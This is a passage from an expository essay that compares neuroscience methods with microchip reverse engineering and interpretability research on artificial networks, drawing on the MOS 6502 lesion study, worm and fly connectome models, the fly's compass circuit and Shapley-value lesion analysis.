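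These are real parts of the design, and the method found them without any prior information about them. It suits signals like the clock because many transistors switch in step with it. A carry inside the adder involves few transistors and depends on a combination of digits, so a sum of six shared patterns is unlikely to reveal it. Jonas and Kording also needed their list of known signals to recognise what they had found. Without it, they would have had six unlabelled curves and would still have had to work out that one of them showed when the processor was storing a number.

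### Was it a fair test?

The audience was split when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop before publication, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Some people said they had thought of the same experiment years earlier, and others said it attacked a straw man. The straw man criticism has some merit, since Jonas and Kording describe the study as a check on the "naïve use" of the methods, and a careful neuroscientist would not rely on a tuning curve alone.

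Jonas and Kording answered some of the criticism in a public question session, published as *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017). Jonas said that one critic thought the paper only proved that he and Kording were bad experimentalists. Many colleagues accepted the paper's criticism of every method except the one they used themselves. Kording said that statisticians who specialise in methods like Granger causality know that the arrows these methods produce don't show causes, but that every experimentalist he had discussed it with wanted to read them as causes. This evidence is only anecdotal, but if it is right, at least one naive use of these methods is common enough to be worth testing.

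A stronger criticism is that starting a video game involves nearly everything the chip can do, whereas neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability. Jonas and Kording agree that their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. They left such programs for future work, noting that neuroscientists cannot load custom code into an animal.

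A better task would have shown almost fully what the transistor with the missing carry does. If the chip with that fault had added every possible pair of eight-digit binary numbers, about 47% of the sums would have been wrong, each too small by exactly 16. The experiment missed this pattern because it used games and recorded only whether a first frame appeared. Even with the addition task, an error of exactly 16 would be informative only to someone who suspected that the chip adds in binary.

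This leads to the complaint that the study tested methods without hypotheses. Jonas and Kording accept this, and write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Brown had already called for neuroscience to develop a shared theory of mechanisms, comparable to circuit theory in engineering, and to use experiments to rule out specific mechanisms. Jonas and Kording reply that hypotheses about the brain are easy enough to test but very hard to find, because there are so many possible models. Somebody may guess the right model if the brain is simple, but if it isn't, guessing and testing may never find it.

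In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster objects that the study never stimulated small groups of parts and watched the result, as neuroscientists have done with groups of neurons in young zebrafish. Benster suggests starting with one transistor and varying the voltages on it until its behaviour is clear, then doing the same with handfuls of transistors to discover the basic logic gates, then with adders and other small circuits, and finally with whole modules.

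This method would probably work on a 6502, but only with the wiring diagram. There are about 6.3 trillion ways to choose four transistors out of 3,510, and almost none of those groups would be a logic gate. The diagram shows which transistors connect to each other, which narrows the choice to a manageable number. Benster doubts that the method would work on brains above the level of the single neuron, since nobody knows what a brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like a chip's.

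It also isn't obvious when such a programme has succeeded. Apart from Wang and Kording's scores, the verdicts on the chip analyses are judgements about whether a result amounts to understanding. Partly in response to this problem, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as finding a faithful summary of a system in as few bits as possible, so the simulator doesn't qualify.

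The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A brain doesn't always respond the same way to the same situation, and it has spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Evolution shaped it over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. A processor's software is separate from its hardware, but in a brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections.

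Randomness and spare circuits in a brain make recordings noisier and lesions harder to interpret, so the chip was, if anything, the easier case for these methods. But the chip's reliance on software is a relevant difference. Everything that distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall is in the game cartridge, so no transistor could have been specific to either game. Learning a skill physically changes a brain, and some of its neurons may really be specialised for that skill. A lesion that affects only one behaviour is therefore somewhat better evidence of specialisation in a brain than in a processor, though still far from proof.

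Jonas and Kording similarly concede that tuning curves are more justified in brains, because brain areas seem to be more modular, though they warn that this modularity may be an illusion. They also advise caution about generalising from chips to brains. So their results don't prove that the same methods fail on brains. But they do undermine a common reason for trusting the methods, because the orderly and plausible results that inspire this trust also appeared on the chip.

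*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, draws a different conclusion from the same resemblance. It points out that many people believe brains work nothing like digital computers. If a digital chip produces recordings that look like a brain's, then recordings of this kind can't be evidence for that belief. This is correct, but such recordings can't be evidence against the belief either.

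### How engineers work out an unknown chip

Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip because Greg James and colleagues, the Visual6502 team, had recovered its wiring from photographs. The team dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through light microscopes, in 72 overlapping tiles with 342 million pixels in total. They then used software and much manual work to trace the layers of metal and silicon and find where they form transistors.

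The team could not photograph the layer that marks the chip's pull-ups, which are transistors that hold a wire at 1 until another transistor pulls it down to 0. The chip has 1,018 of these, besides the 3,510 transistors that switch. The team could work out where the pull-ups were from the surrounding circuit only because they knew how engineers built logic gates in the 1970s. The reconstruction runs the original games, which is good evidence that they got it right.

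Engineers still do this work to check chips for sabotage, counterfeiting or security flaws. It has become much harder because a modern chip can contain billions of transistors in many layers. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026), a survey of 187 papers, describes how analysts strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the wires and recognise components. One established method compares the images with a library of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. If there is no library, analysts can often build one by looking for repeated patterns.

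The result is a netlist, but *Highway to HAL* (2019) explains that a netlist recovered this way has no meaningful names, no module boundaries and no hierarchy. The analyst is then in roughly the same position as a neuroscientist with a complete connectome, except that the analyst knows exactly what each logic gate does.

*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) shows how analysts find an adder in such a netlist. The analysts studied a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose user sets its logic by loading a file. Because each column of an addition passes a carry to the next, they searched for carry gates connected in a row. They then worked out the order of the inputs and checked every candidate against formulas prepared in advance. If the output always equals $A + B$ or $A - B$, the circuit is an adder or a subtractor. If it equals $A + n$ or $A - n$ for a fixed number $n$, it is a counter.

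A program could check an adder for eight-digit binary numbers by trying every pair of inputs. With 32-digit numbers there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. The analysts instead used a solver, a program that can prove by logical deduction that a circuit and a formula agree for every input. Such a proof guarantees that the label "adder" is right. None of the neuroscience methods gave Jonas and Kording that guarantee.

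Registers need a different approach, because they store numbers without calculating anything. The digits of one number usually arrive from the same place, leave for the same place and change at the same time. An algorithm can therefore follow the flow of data and group storage cells that share these patterns. *LADA* (2026) combines data flow with the chip's physical layout. Other researchers have trained neural networks to recognise registers from the surrounding gates. Jonas and Kording's clustering of the wiring had also picked out the transistors that control the registers, which gave them a starting point for identifying registers, but they had no further step to test what the groups did.

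Circuits that control the order of operations are less regular. Analysts often look for loops in the wiring, because a control circuit's next state depends on its present one. Some of the work is still manual. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* reports identifying 615 gates belonging to five interfaces by hand. Automatic tools have gaps even in arithmetic. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes software that turns a netlist into a higher-level model, but leaves finding multipliers, dividers and counters from carry chains to future work.

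Engineers have long worked on these problems. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites case studies from as early as 1999 and a 2013 method by Subramanyan and colleagues that identifies circuits by analysing their function. The success rates of different methods are hard to compare because the field lacks standard test circuits and researchers seldom share their materials. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of all 30 papers that had published software or data, and succeeded with seven. All the software they could obtain ran, and the failures came from missing files, test data and correct answers. These methods clearly work on some chips, but there is much less public evidence of how well they work in general.

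Circuit analysts' successes depend on knowledge that the neuroscience analyses of the 6502 did not use. Analysts know that the circuit handles binary numbers, that it stores them in registers, and that designers reuse the same few arrangements for addition. They also have an exact formula for what an adder should do. Without that formula, an analyst could still find the gates that make up the carry chain, but would see them only as a row of similar gates.

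## From a wiring diagram to function

A neuroscientist with a connectome, unlike a chip analyst with a netlist, usually doesn't know exactly what each part does. Researchers have long argued about how much this matters. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recalls a 2012 public debate at Columbia University in which the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that a complete map of connections could reveal how a brain perceives and remembers. J. Anthony Movshon countered that even with such a map, nobody would understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

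To predict what a system will do, an investigator needs to know both its wiring diagram and how each part responds to its inputs. For example, a diagram in which neurons A and B both connect to neuron C could describe three different circuits. If either input alone can make C fire, C signals "A or B". If C needs both inputs, it signals "A and B". If B inhibits C, then C signals "A without B".

To explain the behaviour, the investigator must also know what the signals stand for. They may know that C fires only when A and B both fire, but have no idea what C is for until they learn that A responds to sugar and B to hunger.

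| System | Connections | Sign and strength of connections | How parts respond | What signals stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS 6502 | Complete | Known | One simple rule | Known from the design |
| Roundworm | Complete | Partly inferred | Mostly assumed | Known for many sensory and motor neurons |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Synapse counts; signs inferred | Mostly assumed | Known for many senses and muscles, and a few inner circuits |
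| Language model | Complete | Exact | Exact | Known for input and output; mostly unknown in between |

One rule covers every transistor on the 6502. A transistor connects two of its terminals when the third is at 1, and a wire is at 0 if a chain of switched-on transistors connects it to ground. Otherwise a pull-up holds the wire at 1. The simulator applies this rule until no wire changes, advances the clock, and repeats. It doesn't need a definition of any instruction or register. The wiring diagram and the rule are therefore enough to predict everything the chip does, but Jonas and Kording had both and their analyses still didn't explain the chip's behavior.

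### The worm's missing signals

Researchers had mapped the connections between the roundworm's 302 neurons by 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared this map with signals measured across most of the worm's head. They used worms with two proteins added to their neurons, one that let the researchers activate a neuron with light and another that glowed more brightly when a neuron was active. They held each worm still and stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes while recording the others. Together, the recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those in the head.

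They called a pair functionally connected if the second neuron responded reliably when they stimulated the first. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed this strict test. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass than other pairs, as expected from the map. But in a large share of the directly connected pairs, the second neuron reliably did not respond.

A signal can also reach a neuron by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They estimated each connection's strength from its number of synapses (the contact points between neurons) and its sign from the genes active in the neurons, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the predicted sizes were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. The researchers then chose the strengths and signs that best fitted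 the measurements, without adding any connections, which improved the fit but still left it poor.

Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the responses were weak or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants.

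Neuropeptides can reverse the apparent sign of a connection. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY through a synapse, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide.

These signals explain only part of the mismatch, because the anatomy also predicted the mutants' responses poorly, though somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. Some of the rest may come from the simulation's assumptions, or from experience changing the connections. The worms were also unusually slow, because the added proteins cut their speed to about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Still, the measured signals predicted which neurons' activity would rise and fall together in undisturbed worms better than the anatomy did. Drifting neuropeptides may matter less in larger brains, where they have further to travel.

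### Simulating a fly's brain with one rule

The fruit fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, and researchers published its full wiring diagram in 2024. In the same year, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated over 127,000 of these neurons using the same rule for each one. The rule treats a neuron like a leaky bucket that fills with input and fires when it is full enough:

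$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - v_{\text{rest}})}{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage and $g$ is its input. The voltage moves towards the level set by the input over a time $T$ of 20 milliseconds, while the input fades over a time $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. Each arriving spike adds 0.275 millivolts to $g$ for every synapse it comes through, or subtracts that amount if the sender is inhibitory. The neuron rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45 and then resets.

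Because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Smaller connections matter only when many spikes arrive close together. Shiu and colleagues chose the 0.275 millivolts themselves and took the other values from earlier work. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits others from a prediction of which chemical it releases.

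They tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fire every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

In their largest test, Shiu and colleagues stimulated 106 types of neuron, first in the model and then in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. About 95% of the predictions were therefore correct, but predicting "no" for every type would have been 87% correct, because only 14 types caused extension. The model's more impressive result is that it found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Across all 164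 predictions that the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons responds to low levels of salt, and researchers had suggested that their activity attracts flies. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding when sugar was weak but would not stop it when sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both.

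The model also made a prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings matched this prediction. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it, but in the model the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons, which cancel its direct effect. Nobody had yet tested those three neurons in a living fly.

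The model's mistakes were informative too. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but it doesn't have this effect in the model. Phantom is inhibitory and connects to another inhibitory neuron, so it probably works by silencing a cell that normally holds feeding back. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was nothing for Phantom to silence. The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides.

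The fly and worm studies tested different things, so the fly model's 91% doesn't show that wiring tells us more about flies than about worms. Most of the fly predictions were yes-or-no answers about short routes from a known sense to a known muscle. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly one worm neuron would respond to another, for arbitrary pairs, which is much harder to predict. Shiu and colleagues also needed to know in advance which fly neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis.

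### Using the task to fill in missing numbers

Shiu and colleagues assumed that all neurons respond alike. Another approach is to use what the circuit has to achieve to estimate how its neurons differ. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 64 types of neuron in the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections in total. It assumes that neurons of one type share the same properties, and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This leaves only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

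They set those numbers by training the model to estimate how things move in video clips, without showing it any recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neuron, T4 and T5, detect motion.

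The model also showed how a T4 neuron detects motion. One T4 neuron that responds to upward movement gets fast excitation from the middle of its field of view and slower inhibition from above. An edge that moves up reaches the middle first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition takes effect. An edge that moves down triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives at about the same time as the excitation and weakens the response. Experiments in flies had found the same arrangement.

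Both the wiring and training on the task were necessary. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but predicted the direction of motion poorly. Trained models given only a coarse list of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

Even together, the wiring and the task didn't always determine how the neurons responded. In some versions, the T4 neuron that should prefer upward movement preferred downward movement, and two of the neurons that feed it had swapped their preferences for light and dark. These versions had an average error on the task only about 0.4% higher than that of the correct versions. A single recording from any of the three neurons would be enough to rule out the incorrect versions.

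*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* studied this problem in general by training a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" with the same connections but different neuron properties. The connections often left several patterns of activity possible. According to a summary of the work for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove this ambiguity, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

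A wiring diagram also predicts activity better when neurons are sparsely connected. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict their activity from the wiring and the task. When each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. Fly neurons are sparsely connected, and their synapse counts give some idea of strength, so the fly's visual system was a favourable case.

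### Larger maps and virtual flies

Most models based on connectomes have predicted functions that researchers already knew from recordings, as John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) used wiring to predict that six cell types help flies see shapes, each responding to the orientation of what is in view. This prediction was riskier because the cells had been little studied, and experiments can now test it.

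Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from many cell types in the fly's visual system. They found that large neurons didn't necessarily respond to a large part of the visual field, although many models assume they do, and that cell types sharing an input didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks connectome models can give a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are unreliable about individual cell types. This seems too pessimistic for the motion detectors, since Lappalainen and colleagues got many details about them right, but those are among the best-studied neurons in the fly. Nobody knows yet how well the method works on less-studied neurons.

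The maps have kept growing. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the central nervous system of a male fly, which has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that researchers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body because the map includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the two.

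许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented such a model in November 2026. The team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons made the virtual fly turn.

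The match in neural activity is better evidence than the walking. Earlier in 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues responded by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid learned to walk realistically. Worms have no legs, so the connectome can't have contained instructions for using them, and those must have come from the training.

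Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggests checking whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. Philip Shiu and colleagues' feeding model passed a similar check, in which they shuffled its connections. Shiu, who now works for Eon, conceded that Eon's virtual fly was not a full copy. Many demonstrations posted online after the male connectome's release have a similar weakness. Mineault notes that a virtual fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber can manage only the track it was trained on and makes little use of its visual input.

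Researchers have mapped only parts of the mouse brain at this level of detail. One map, published in April 2025, covers more than 70,000 synapses among 1,188 excitatory and 164 inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex, and shows that different types of inhibitory neuron tend to connect to different types of excitatory neuron. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* combined recordings and wiring from the same neurons, and found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. This doesn't contradict Currier and Clandinin, because a tendency across thousands of neurons can be real and still be a poor guide to any one of them. A map of a single moment also can't show how experience changes connections, which is likely to matter more in a mouse than in a fly.

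### The fly's compass

The fly's sense of direction is a case where the wiring did lead to a convincing explanation. The explanation began with mammals, which have neurons that each fire when the animal faces a particular way. Theorists proposed decades ago that such neurons could work as a ring attractor. In this theory, the neurons form a circle with one position for each direction, and the connection between two neurons depends on the angle between their directions. A simple version is

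$$w = J_1\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2) - J_0$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two directions, and $J_1$ and $J_0$ are constants. If $J_1$ is 3 and $J_0$ is 1, neurons with the same direction excite each other with a strength of 2. Neurons a quarter-turn apart inhibit each other with a strength of 1, and neurons on opposite sides with a strength of 4. Activity in one place therefore keeps itself going and suppresses activity elsewhere, which leaves a single bump on the ring.

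The formula depends only on the difference between the two directions, so the bump is equally stable anywhere on the ring. This lets it act as a memory. It stays in place when there is no input, and a signal that the animal is turning can move it around the ring.

In mammals, these neurons are scattered across several brain regions, and according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, researchers have not yet been able to measure how they connect. In the fly, the ring is visible. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* describes how the branches of the fly's compass neurons form a circle inside a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, where adjacent neurons respond most strongly to adjacent directions.

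Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from these neurons in walking flies and saw a single bump of activity that moved round the ring as the fly turned. The bump stayed in place when the fly stopped and kept following the fly's turns in darkness. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists other observed behaviour that the theory predicts. When the fly saw two competing landmarks, the bump settled on one and only occasionally switched to the other. When a landmark moved, the bump slid or jumped to follow it. Kakaria and de Bivort's model, built from the anatomy, reproduced this kind of behaviour.

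The anatomy also explains how turning moves the bump. The compass neurons send their signals to a second structure, shaped like a bicycle's handlebars, which holds one copy of the bump in its left half and another in its right. Other neurons carry the activity back to the ring, slightly clockwise of the bump from one half and slightly anticlockwise from the other. When the fly turns, one half becomes more active, so the ring receives stronger input on one side of the bump and the bump moves in that direction. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified this arrangement and showed that it allows the bump to track turns in the dark.

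Stimulation experiments tested the connections directly. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, activated one type of neuron with light while recording from another, for 70 pairs of cell types. Most earlier models relied on the assumption that two neurons were connected if their branches overlapped under a light microscope. One type of neuron responds to wind direction but has no direct effect on the compass. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* later showed that this is because it has no direct synapses onto the compass neurons.

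Researchers can now use the compass to study other behaviour. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* found that the bump stays aligned with flies' heading when they follow the edge of a plume of scent, and that the smell doesn't change the signal.

The wiring alone wouldn't have revealed what the ring was for. A ring can store any quantity that returns to its starting point, such as the time of day or the position of a leg during a step. Researchers knew that this one stores direction because they had recorded from it while flies turned, and they knew from the earlier theory what to look for. They then used the wiring to explain how the circuit works.

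### Complete access to artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks have access to every quantity that is missing from a connectome. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that this makes their work much easier than neuroscience. They can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and the neurons don't change between experiments.

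Olah also described an experiment that is hard to do in a brain. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might be detecting ears, fur, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. To find out, a program starts with a picture of random noise and adjusts it step by step to make the neuron respond more strongly. Whatever appears in the picture is there because it increased the response. Neuroscientists can do something similar with an artificial network as a stand-in for a brain, but then the picture may contain things that excite only the stand-in.

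Another advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Olah and colleagues at other institutions all knew that a particular neuron in the image network InceptionV1 detected cars, whereas two mice have different neurons. The advantage over studying worms and flies is smaller, because their brains are so alike that researchers can find the same named neurons in different animals.

Olah's comparison of neuron counts is also more favourable for image networks than for language models. The first stage of the human visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones, because the network uses copies of the same neuron at every position in the picture. At an hour per neuron, one person could study them all in about six months. A language model also reuses its neurons, applying each to every token, but a large model can have millions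 of different neurons. At the same pace, five million would take about 2,500 working years. Automation can reduce the time, but somebody still has to check the results.

Artificial networks also lack most of the clues that anatomy provides. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of only ten neurons has more than 3.6 million equivalent orders. A trained network might contain a compass like the fly's, but its neurons could be anywhere in that order. An investigator could recover the ring by sorting the neurons according to their connections, or by compressing recordings of their activity, a method that has revealed a ring-like pattern in mammals. The ring would still be much harder to notice than a circle of cells under a microscope.

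Brains have other helpful features. Neurons come in types that researchers can recognise by shape, so a discovery about one T4 neuron applies to hundreds of others. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that a brain uses more energy when its computations run for longer or spread too widely, which favours keeping them concentrated in space and time. Standard training doesn't usually penalise an artificial network for long or widely spread computations.

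The biggest difficulty is working out what the signals stand for. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but which no longer contains the programmer's names for things. An engineer can follow each instruction in such a program but can't understand it without working out what the numbers in memory represent.

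*Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) says that neuroscientists have become far better at recording brain activity over the past decade, but still lack a theory of how that activity produces intelligent behaviour.

Complete access makes ideas much easier to test. When Shiu and colleagues studied how flies respond to water, they silenced 200 neurons one at a time in their model, but tested only 11 in living flies. In an artificial network, an investigator could run all 200 tests on the network itself. But someone still needs an idea worth testing. Theorists proposed the ring attractor decades before anyone saw one in a fly, whereas researchers are still looking for equivalent theories of most of what happens between a language model's input and output.

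## Removing parts: redundancy and compensation

Shiu and colleagues silenced 200 neurons in their model fly, one at a time, and measured how the output changed. This method reveals a part's role only if several assumptions hold. The lesion must remove the part and disturb nothing else. The other parts must carry on as before, neither taking over the missing part's job nor failing because they have lost their usual input. The part's contribution must not depend on which other parts are present. The test must also require what the part does. Starting a video game, for example, was a poor test of a transistor in an adder. Brains and language models often violate the assumptions about the other parts.

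### A system with two parts

Suppose that a system has two parts, A and B, and that its performance is 1 when it works fully and 0 when it fails. The parts could share the work in several ways:

| Case | Both present | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ each | −1 |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ each | +1 |
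| Each does half the work | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ each | 0 |
| Neither matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0 |

Suppose two parts together produce a performance of 1. The effects of lesioning each part alone need not add up to 1. They add up to 0 if either part suffices, because neither lesion has any effect, and to 2 if both parts are needed, because each lesion destroys the whole performance.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the performance without this error. It adds the parts in every possible order, records how much the performance rises when each part joins, and takes the average. Part A can join first or second, so its value is

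$$\varphi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(AB) - v(B)]$$

where $v(AB)$ is the performance with both parts, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ are the performances with only one, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the performance with neither. If either part suffices, this gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If both are needed, it gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. The shares are fair, but they are the same for two opposite arrangements. The interaction term separates them:

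$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either part suffices, which indicates redundancy, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if both are needed.

Both formulas include $v(\varnothing)$, which an investigator can measure only by removing both parts at once. Without that measurement, two parts that back each other up look exactly like two parts that do nothing.

Real networks contain several of these arrangements. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorted the connections inside language models into similar groups, then tested the groups by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did much more damage than removing one when the connections contributed independently, but about as much when the component needed both.

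### Lesions in a game-playing network

The number of possible combinations of parts doubles with every extra part, so Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used simulated evolution to produce a network of only 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

Removing either of two input neurons badly hurt the network's play, while removing most of the others, including one called neuron 0, made little difference. Fakhar and Hilgetag then cut the connections one at a time. The most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, which hurt play more than removing the neuron with all 11 of its connections.

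Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting the self-connection makes neuron 0 overactive, so the player stands still and gets shot. Cutting the exciting input as well restores normal play, because there is then no excitation to inhibit. Neuroscientists call this a Sprague effect, after a similar result in cats, in which a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first.

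If normal play counts as 1 and freezing as 0, the two-part formulas give the brake a Shapley value of +½, the exciting input −½, and the pair an interaction of +1. Fakhar and Hilgetag's estimates for the whole network had the same signs. They used 1,000 random orders of the parts for the Shapley values and 100 for the interactions, which take longer to compute. They also ranked neuron 0 as the most important, which the single lesions had missed.

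The exciting input has a negative Shapley value because the value averages over many damaged networks, including those that have already lost the brake. The input does harm only in those networks. Removing it from the intact network changes nothing, so it does no harm in normal play. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value to decide where to look, but they found out how the brake works by recording the neurons around it.

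The single-lesion ranking had also passed a consistency check. The lesions that most changed the correlations between neurons tended to be the ones that most reduced the score. This agreement could easily have given an investigator false confidence in the ranking, because both measurements came from single lesions and missed the same effects.

Researchers have started to use Shapley values on human brains. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divides the brain into 150 areas and one region for everything else. In patients, though, the combinations of damaged areas depend on where strokes happen to occur, and many combinations may never appear.

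### Silenced and damaged brains

Rapid eye movements in primates are almost a case where either of two parts is enough. *Methods matter* explains that the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. An animal that permanently loses one of these areas has only temporary trouble with rapid eye movements, but one that loses both has lasting trouble.

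The two-part table doesn't include time, so it can't show the temporary trouble. Otchy and colleagues (2015) studied such a period in zebra finches, songbirds that learn a courtship song when young. When they used a drug to silence a brain region called Nif, the song immediately became much worse. But when they destroyed Nif, the song recovered by itself within days.

Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, which helps control the song. Silencing Nif disturbed the activity of HVC, and after permanent damage this disturbance faded as the song returned. Neurons in HVC probably adjusted to the loss of input until their activity was back to normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes general rules for such inferences and uses the experiment to show that sudden silencing can disrupt other circuits instead of isolating what one region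 does.

Together, the two experiments suggest that HVC normally depends on Nif's input to work properly but can learn to do without it, and that the memory of the song is mostly outside Nif. Someone who had only silenced Nif might have concluded that it produces the song, while someone who had only destroyed it and tested the birds a week later might have concluded that it plays no part in singing.

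The same study found a similar contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever. Silencing their motor cortex with the drug impaired the skill, but rats with permanent damage there recovered it. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, stimulating the motor cortex with light also impaired the skill, so the impairment wasn't specific to the drug.

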